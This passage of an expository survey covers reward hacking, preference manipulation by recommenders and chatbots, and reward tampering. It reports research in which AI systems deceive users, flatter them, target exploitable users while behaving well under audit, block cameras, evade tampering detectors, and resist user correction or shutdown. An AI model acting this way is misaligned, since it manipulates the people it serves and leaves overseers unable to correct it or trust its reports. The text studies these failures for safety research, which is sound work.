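The drawback, as they point out, is that the reward function can no longer learn. Freezing it protects it from the system's influence, but the system can still exploit its existing errors. Retraining it on whatever the system produces can correct those errors, but also lets the system influence the reward. New labels avoid both problems only if the sample includes cases that the system would not have selected, and if the raters' judgements stay independent of what the system has shown them.

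## Feedback loops that run through the people who give the feedback

A system can influence the people who rate it as well as its data. A news app rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding articles its readers like or by changing its readers so that they click more often. Even an accurate count of clicks doesn't show which of these happened.

### Hidden incentives to change an audience

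*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems whose behaviour changes the distribution of their own inputs. A news site can do this by changing who reads it. Suppose the site predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half its readers and 60% for the rest, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If its recommendations drive away the less predictable half, overall accuracy rises to 90%, although the site predicts nobody's clicks better than before. The site can also change individual readers. The paper cites research in which people who had seen a fake news story found it more credible afterwards, which presumably makes them more interested in similar stories.

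An incentive is hidden when a behaviour would raise the score but the learner acts as if it would not. For example, a system trained only on immediate reward gains nothing in training from making its users easier to please later. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the reward function stays the same.

To test this, the researchers had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current reward by half a point and raised the next one by a full point. The researchers wanted the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should never have cooperated. Agents trained by a standard method almost never did, but many cooperated once the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. That selection favours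 learners that have improved their own future circumstances. Agents trained by Q-learning, another common method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though they were set to ignore future rewards and trained without population-based training.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Showing a user an article increased that user's interest in similar ones, and users came back more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the site's predictions more accurate, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so the result is about training methods, not real readers.

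One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it does not benefit from changes it has made. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not on a simulated news site.

### A reader whose taste can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change. Besides the state of the world $s_t$, their model tracks the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action $a_t$ can change both, with probabilities

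$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same action can be good according to one and bad according to another.

Suppose a news app shows a reader one item a day for two days. Each item is either a careful report or a piece written to provoke outrage, and the reader rates it out of 10. A single outrage piece permanently changes the reader's taste, starting the next day.

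| Reader's taste | Rating of a report | Rating of an outrage piece |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6 | 3 |
| Changed | 2 | 10 |

Two reports earn 6 + 6 = 12 points. Two outrage pieces earn 3 on the first day, when the reader dislikes them, and 10 on the second, for a total of 13. An app that maximises total ratings will therefore change the reader's taste instead of serving it. Over $T$ days, the advantage of doing so is

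$$3 + 10(T - 1) - 6T = 4T - 7,$$

which is 1 point for two days and 113 points for thirty.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for settings with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch.

The calculation counts a point from the changed reader the same as a point from the original one. If ratings were rescaled so that each taste's favourite item scored 1, two reports would score 2 in total and two outrage pieces only 1.5. The incentive comes from the changed reader giving higher ratings, and a system that counts clicks or minutes of reading doesn't correct for that.

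Planning only one day ahead would also protect this reader, because a report earns more on the first day. But a system with such a short horizon would not account for the harm done by clickbait, which raises engagement today but later erodes users' trust in the site. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Which preferences should count

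The app's designer could also judge both days by a single taste, either the reader's original one or the one they ended up with.

| Ratings that count | Two reports | Two outrage pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Each day's taste | 12 | 13 |
| Initial taste | 12 | 6 |
| Final taste | 12 | 20 |

Optimizing for people's final preferences gives the system the strongest incentive to change people, because the reader's original objections no longer count. The objective still seems attractive because people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this objective, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

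Training on initial preferences protects the reader in this example, but it can also entrench harmful preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have questioned them. Retraining it on the user's current preferences would not necessarily help, because the chatbot may have kept them from changing.

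Optimising a person's initial preferences can even lead a system to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant serving this ambition encourages him to become one. He then finds he hates the life, but the assistant keeps him in it because his earlier self wanted it.

A designer could instead treat one set of preferences as authoritative, such as those a person would have without cognitive biases, but that requires a moral judgement about which preferences are right. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either encourage objectionable influence or be so cautious that doing nothing is the only acceptable policy. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that these failures are possible, not that they are common. The failures arise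 even though the analysis assumes that the designer knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so better measurement would not solve the problem.

### Models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the test situations, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

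When simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and gave good feedback to a chatbot that supported them, the chatbot learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with extreme political views. In both cases, it flattered evaluators who already held the view or desire. In a third task, the problem was again partial observability, because users could not see that a booking had failed and the chatbot told them it had succeeded.

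The fourth task comes closest to changing people. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to try it. Those who tried it had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and the users were simulated by language models. The result therefore shows that a chatbot can learn such a strategy in training when one exists, but not that the strategy would work on real users.

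They also ran the drugs-and-theft task with only some of the users exploitable. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and to behave well with everyone else. This makes the fault hard to find. Even if the model misbehaved with every one of those users, a random sample of 50 conversations would include none of them 36% of the time. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

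Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini flagged as harmful often helped. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

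El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated audiences to study competition. Two open models with 8 billion parameters wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. The table gives results for the version in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50%. The last column is the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for false or misleading claims.

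| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Flagged messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91%, 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70%, 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08%, 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66%, 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78%, 5.53% |

Some large percentage increases reflect only a few messages. Qwen's sales pitches became 40% more likely to misrepresent the product, but that is about four extra pitches in 1,024, and its win rate hardly improved. Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar data instead of by biography, misleading sales pitches and populist election messages still increased, but false claims in election messages did not increase on average.

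Real people also compared pairs of product descriptions by Llama. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, at least for sales. However, the simulated audience kept the same personas throughout, and nobody tested whether the real participants' tastes had changed. The experiment shows models learning to appeal to an audience, sometimes with false claims that the audience had no way to check.

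### Two products with real users

About half a year after the paper by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest explanation.

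The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the company had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions.

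That user test also included thumbs-up ratings among its measures, so it could miss the same problem as the training reward. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on both.

This is evidence that a product with 500 million weekly users at the time flattered its evaluators. It may also have changed some of them, since fuelling someone's anger can affect what they want next, but OpenAI reported no measurements of that. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help against flattery that users come to regret, but not if a user's standards had changed, because that user would be satisfied in the long term too.

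Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a longer record of training on engagement. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters for users to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared answers, and Meta trained reward models on their choices. Meta also selected training examples using predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Users' conversations with each version then supplied training material for the next.

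Meta tested every released version for a week on randomly chosen users and compared their engagement with that of users on the current version. It measured how regularly people used the product (breadth) and how much active users used it (depth). Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement, and the exception was version 12. On users' conversations, the reward model preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with a typical 50–65%. But breadth rose by only 0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%.

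Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted the reward model. On conversations from internal testing, version 12's win rate under the reward model was only 43.7%, which supports this explanation. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. Version 12 is therefore an example of the ordinary overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, not of people being changed or flattered.

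The successful versions are more relevant to whether these systems change people, but they do not answer that question. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2% in a week. Users may have enjoyed a better product or begun to form a habit they would not have chosen, and the engagement figures would look the same in both cases.

### Persuasion and manipulation

All useful communication changes people. A teacher who changes nobody's mind has failed, and a collision warning that makes a driver brake changes the data that the warning system learns from. Krueger and colleagues accept this and do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

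The objection rules out a simple ban on influence. But the incentive is still not harmless, because a system rewarded for people's reactions gets the same reward whether it changes people for the better or for the worse. Suppose the news app recommended string quartets instead of outrage pieces, and the listener was lukewarm at first and then loved them. With the same ratings as before, the mathematics would be identical, but many people would call the change an education. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling one of their examples with a different story. Persuasion and manipulation cannot be told apart by ratings alone, so the distinction has to rest on something else, such as how the change came about.

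One possible test is whether the system said anything false. This would catch the chatbot that lied about bookings and a sales pitch in El and Zou's study that invented a silicone case for a watch. But the question about the weather in New York would pass, because it served to hide a failed booking without stating anything false. GPT-4o-mini could recognise open encouragement of drug use but often failed to recognise such subtle steering as harmful.

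Another test is whether the person approves of the change, but the answer can depend on when they are asked. The reader in the two-day example would reject the change beforehand and might welcome it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions directly evaluate changes in their own preferences, which the current model does not allow. People could then object to being influenced in a certain way even if they liked the result. The objective would include that objection, but it would still not settle whose objection counts if the person's earlier and later selves disagree.

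Even researchers who study manipulation have to make such judgements. El and Zou count populist rhetoric as a harm because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, but they acknowledge that it can reflect genuine public feeling. Campaigners who share that feeling might see the same message as honest persuasion.

### Penalties and the baseline they need

A designer could subtract points when a system changes someone's preferences. In the two-day example, any penalty above 1 point makes the app choose reports. Over thirty days, a one-off penalty would have to exceed 113 points, so a penalty for each day the reader's taste differs from what it was works better. A penalty of 4 points a day removes the advantage of changing the reader's taste, however long the reader uses the app. But it would also stop the app from changing tastes in harmless ways, such as introducing someone to string quartets.

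The penalty also needs a baseline to measure change against. If the baseline is the reader's initial taste, the app loses points when readers' tastes change on their own, so it has an incentive to prevent that. Krueger and colleagues warn about this when they distinguish removing an incentive to change people from adding an incentive to keep them the same.

Carroll and colleagues instead define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences a person if

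$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing and $H$ is the number of steps. They point to earlier work on recommender systems, including a 2022 paper by Carroll and others on penalising induced preference shifts, that tried to approximate this baseline.

What counts as inaction is often unclear. For a news app, it could mean showing no items or showing them in order of publication. The choice matters under the most cautious objective that Carroll and colleagues propose, which accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Suppose inaction in the two-day example means showing nothing, which every reader rates at 0. Two outrage pieces then pass, because they score 6 points by the initial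 taste and 20 by the changed one. If inaction instead means that the reader gets two reports from a newspaper, it scores 12 points by the initial taste, and the outrage pieces fail because they score only 6.

Designers would also have to estimate how people's preferences develop without the system. They could withhold it from a random group and track how that group's preferences change. In Meta's tests, the comparison group instead used the current version of the chatbot. Even with a group that had no access, designers could measure only the average change, not what a particular user would have come to want. The group's members would also still talk to friends who use the system.

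The natural course of someone's preferences is also not always good. A reader might have drifted into conspiracy theories without the app. A penalty for departing from that baseline would apply to an app that changed the reader's mind with accurate reports, but not to one that let the reader drift.

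## How an agent can change the process that computes its reward

The readers who rate a news app are part of the world the app acts on, just as the sensors, cables and programs that produce rewards in other systems are part of the world those systems act on. The cleaning robot, for example, may be able to reach the camera and the computer that produce its reward. Textbook reinforcement learning leaves this out, because it treats the reward as a function of the state and assumes that no action can alter that function.

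### Agents inside their environment

*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares two imaginary characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that score best. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

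Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known theoretical model of a general learning agent, resembles Alexei. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also doesn't consider environments that contain a second AIXI, because AIXI is itself uncomputable.

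For an embedded agent, choosing the best action is hard even to define. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and first searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because a false premise implies anything. Demski and Garrabrant show that a program written to act on such proofs will, with enough time to search, find a proof of this statement and take the $5.

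Reward tampering is a more practical consequence of embedding. The code that computes Emmy's score is part of her environment, so she may be able to change it, whereas Alexei cannot reach the code that computes his.

### Where an agent can intervene

The route from the world to the observed reward has several stages. The state $S_t$ produces an observation $O_t$, the implemented reward function turns the observation into a number, and the number travels to the agent. In many systems, feedback from people also updates the reward function over time. An agent can raise its observed reward at any of these stages:

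- It can change the state in the way the designer intended, by cleaning the office.
- It can change what the sensors report. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.
- It can change the program that computes the reward. In some versions of *Super Mario*, certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which could be used to set the score.
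- It can change the number after the program has computed it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents this with a function $d_s$ that converts the correct reward into the observed one. If the agent has rigged the output to read 1, then $d_s(r) = 1$ for every $r$.
- It can change the feedback that trains the reward function, for example by replacing the manufacturer's wireless update with one of its own.

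*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "input tampering" for interference with what the sensors report, and groups the other three kinds of interference as tampering with the reward function. "Wireheading" is an older term that alludes to experiments from 1954, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button until they forgot to eat and sleep. Some researchers use it only for tampering with the reward program or its output, while others use it for any manipulation of the measurement.

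The boat that circled in its lagoon hacked its reward but did not tamper with it, because the scoring program ran unaltered. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that the two problems need different remedies. A better scoring rule would have fixed the boat's behavior, but no rule helps if the agent controls the scoring program's output, so the designer has to take that control away.

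Whether an action counts as tampering also depends on what the designer assumed. A robot can legitimately change its camera image by turning its head, but it is tampering if it holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens, even though the camera still works as built. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering as influence that breaks the conditions under which the designer expected the reward to reflect the task.

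### A gridworld with an alterable reward function

Their main example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. The reward has the general form $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ stands for parameters that can change over time. Here there are two, one for each kind of object:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

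Each parameter has its own tile on the grid and flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start these values are swapped, so the agent earns reward for rocks.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. Once the objects are in place, each time step brings the following rewards:

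| Behaviour | Rock and diamond parameters | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, bring the diamond | −1, +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, bring the rocks | +1, −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond parameter, bring everything | +1, +1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward over a long enough period will make both parameters positive and collect everything. Avoiding the user counts as tampering too, because the designer assumed that the agent would pass the user and receive the correction.

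### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow from one variable to another means the first may affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. Both conditions can hold only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through the event, to a reward. The gridworld has two such chains from the first action $A_1$ to the next reward $R_2$:

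$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

The agent can raise its reward through the state, by moving a diamond, or through $\Theta_2$, by flipping a parameter. If a designer removes every causal chain from the agent's actions to its reward that passes through the parameters, the agent has no instrumental goal to change them, however capable it is.

The test can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists. An arrow means only that one variable may depend on another, and the actual dependence can be zero. If a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the diagram still contains the chain through $\Theta_2$, but the agent gains nothing by flipping a parameter, so we need numbers like those in the table to show that an incentive exists. The test can rule out an incentive only if the diagram is correct, because a missing arrow is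 an assumption about the world that may be false.

Another rule is that if a variable affects reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, a robot that uses a camera only for navigation has a reason to wipe the lens but no reason to cover it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied input tampering by imagining an agent modelled on AIXI with a "delusion box", which lets it change its own observations however it chooses. They argued that an agent that maximises reward will use the box. An agent that tries to reach a goal will also use it, because it can make its observations show that the goal has been reached, and an agent that tries to predict its observations will use it to make them perfectly predictable. They argued that an agent that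 seeks knowledge will not consistently use the box, presumably because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

The argument for the reward maximiser is that the box gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while the outside world gives less on average. Suppose the world gives 0.9 per step, the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the box exists, and looking for it takes ten unrewarded steps. The agent loses 9 points by looking and gains an expected 0.001 points at every later step, so looking increases its expected total reward if it has more than 9,010 steps left when it starts. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs.

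An agent has less incentive to tamper with its observations if its reward function uses the same ones, because an agent that blinds itself can no longer act well. Everitt and colleagues point out that giving the reward function separate sensors removes this deterrent. Limiting the reward does not reliably prevent tampering either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports two toy tasks in which agents still wireheaded a signal with a capped total reward, even though solving the task was the best policy in every setting the researchers checked.

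### Why observed rewards cannot reveal their own corruption

In their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels, Everitt and colleagues show that an agent cannot work out from its rewards alone which of them are false. They measure an agent's regret, which is how far its total true reward falls short of the best possible total. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

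In the house robot example, the reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so showering and baking cakes both give an observed reward of 1. In one possible world, baking is truly worth 1 and showering 0. In another, showering is worth 1 and baking 0, and the false reading comes from the kitchen. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. If it spends $n$ of 100 steps in the shower and the rest baking, its regret is $n$ in the first world and $100 - n$ in the second. Its regret is therefore at least 50 in one of them, half the maximum of 100.

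The proof extends this to any set of states by constructing a second world, which replaces every true reward $r$ with $1 - r$ and adjusts the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. Any policy that earns more true reward in one world therefore earns correspondingly less in the other.

Everitt and colleagues consider the result unsurprising because unlimited corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. Every defence therefore needs an assumption about where corruption can occur. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states, such as being back in the laboratory, are safe, and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Even then, agents that reason correctly about possible corruption can come close to the maximum regret.

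Two measures help under this assumption. The designer can let the agent learn about a state from outside that state. For example, a supervisor in the laboratory can tell it that showering is worthless. The agent can also choose at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of taking the highest. If two of 100 such states are corrupt, it chooses a corrupt state 2% of the time, whereas an agent that takes the maximum always chooses one if the corrupt states have the highest observed rewards.

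### Judging plans by the current reward function

A designer can try to lock up or encrypt the reward program, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get round most defences. They look instead for designs in which tampering gains the agent nothing. One of these, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, makes the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. At time $k$ it maximises the second of these sums instead of the first:

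$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Here $m$ is the last time step. In the gridworld, the starting parameters assign a value of 2 to a goal area with two rocks and 1 to a goal area with two rocks and a diamond. The agent therefore no longer prefers to flip the diamond parameter and bring the diamond to the goal area along with the rocks.

The user's correction changes the parameters too, so the agent might resist it for the same reason. If the agent visits the user, it will then collect the diamond, an outcome its current parameters value at −1. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues call such agents TI-considering. TI stands for time inconsistency, the tendency of an agent with a changing reward function to undo its own earlier work.

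A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would always pursue its current objective. It expects to collect rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user stands on its direct route, so it receives the correction and then collects the diamond.

Choosing between these designs means choosing between protecting a reward function and letting people correct it. A TI-considering agent would avoid an accident that scrambled its parameters, but it would also avoid a user who wanted to repair them. A TI-ignoring agent avoids neither. It doesn't seek correction either, so it would keep collecting rocks if the user weren't on its route. It may also waste effort, for instance by collecting rocks that it has to remove after the correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a similar result for shutdown. If an agent receives no reward after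 it is switched off, the optimal policy resists shutdown whenever continuing has a higher expected value than shutting down.

Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other people or systems can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on the parameters themselves. For TI-considering agents, the parameters must also carry no information about how the world will develop.

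A third option is to have the agent treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible. It has no reason to forge evidence, since it learns nothing from a correction it wrote itself. However, the designer has to specify how the user's behaviour reflects what the user wants, and an agent with a wrong specification may dismiss a genuine correction. The agent may also have an incentive to get information by unacceptable means, such as forceful interrogation.

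### A practical test of current values

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned the idea of judging changes by current values into a training method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. When the agent receives a reward that its learned reward model did not predict, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies using the current reward model and value estimates. The agent learns from the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

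In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An agent trained in the ordinary way exploited the switch, while one trained with the new method kept collecting diamonds. In all seven tasks, agents trained with the new method performed about as well by the end of training as an agent trained on the true reward.

The method needs initial data without reward hacking, and in the task where the researchers removed this data, it did no better than ordinary training. The method also made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the simulated robots. A simpler alternative, freezing the reward model after the initial training, matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so comparing copies mattered mainly in the other two.

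Because the method protects whatever the agent currently values, it can also entrench a mistake. If the reward model for a boat race has already learned to reward hitting targets, the method will accept experiences that lead the boat to circle endlessly.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

Basing reward on the agent's beliefs, discussed earlier as an answer to partial observability, also defends against the delusion box, which is why Hibbard proposed it. In a second gridworld from Everitt and colleagues, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can attach pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward function that counts diamonds in the latest image rewards the agent for attaching the pictures. If the reward instead depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are, the pictures don't increase it, provided that the agent's model of the world keeps track of them.

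As before, the drawback is that the agent needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself. This is a fair point about gross errors, but not about subtler ones, such as the cleaning robot's false belief that it has a helpful colleague.

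The model is also part of the agent, and training changes it. Suppose a model represents its belief about a room as two numbers, and (0.9, 0.1) means that the room is probably clean. After retraining, the same numbers might mean that the room is probably dirty, and a fixed reward function would then reward the agent for a dirty room. A TI-considering agent could prevent this by protecting its model from retraining, but that would also block improvements. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to protect its model, but its designers must keep updating how the reward function interprets the model's beliefs.

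A reward function could instead use the complete history of actions and observations. For the second gridworld, it could give a reward only if the agent goes one step up, then right, and then stops. Tampering with the camera would then earn the agent nothing, but a designer who can write this rule has already solved the task and could program the moves directly.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with a supervisor who scores each action by how good its long-term consequences are likely to be. The agent picks the action with the highest expected approval and does no further planning. Tampering is still possible, because an action can corrupt the score the agent receives for it. In decoupled approval, the agent therefore draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and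 asks the supervisor to score the other, and training uses only that score.

Suppose the agent can work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. Ordinary approval scores the action the agent just took, so pressing scores 10 and working scores 1. Now suppose the agent takes each action half the time and asks for approval of an action drawn separately. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50% chance that it has just pressed the button, so the button adds 5 points on average. Working then scores 6 on average and pressing scores 5, which preserves the correct difference of 1 point.

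The general argument concerns the policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval and $c$ the corruption caused by the action it carries out. Because $k$ and $c$ are independent,

$$E\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] = E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + E[c]\;E\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

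The last factor is zero, since the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. On average, training therefore moves the policy as if there were no corruption.

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asked about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. If pressing the button added 10 points only to questions about pressing it, those questions would average 5 points, compared with 1 point for questions about working.

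The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The score is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The table gives results for a task where the agent must unlock a door to reach a large apple. An episode counts as tampering if the displayed score differs from the correct one by more than 10 at any point.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
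|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, not stored in the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

In the last row, an agent with nothing to gain still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, and the best decoupled agent tampered no more often than that. Ordinary approval also greatly reduced tampering, because an agent that does not plan ahead has no reason to seek out the blocks. The agent trained with ordinary approval still moved blocks that lay on its way to the apples, and decoupling reduced this. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

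These results come from only two training runs per method, and the approval came from a network already trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of actions that the agent never carried out, which may be harder than judging visible results. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than people could score one by one.

### Myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval

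Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, concentrate on tampering that takes more than one step. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward also reinforces the earlier actions that made it possible. MONA trains each action $a_i$ only on its immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's approval $r^A$:

$$\max_{a_i}\; r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

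The overseer bases approval on an estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can still learn long tasks, but only through steps that make sense to the overseer.

In one test, an agent on a grid gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent trained to plan ahead learns to push one box in front of the camera so it can score with both boxes. This move earns nothing immediately, so under MONA the agent learns to block the camera only if the overseer approves.

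Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

They also tested MONA on language models. In one task, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, its observed reward was lower but its code was better. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its code.

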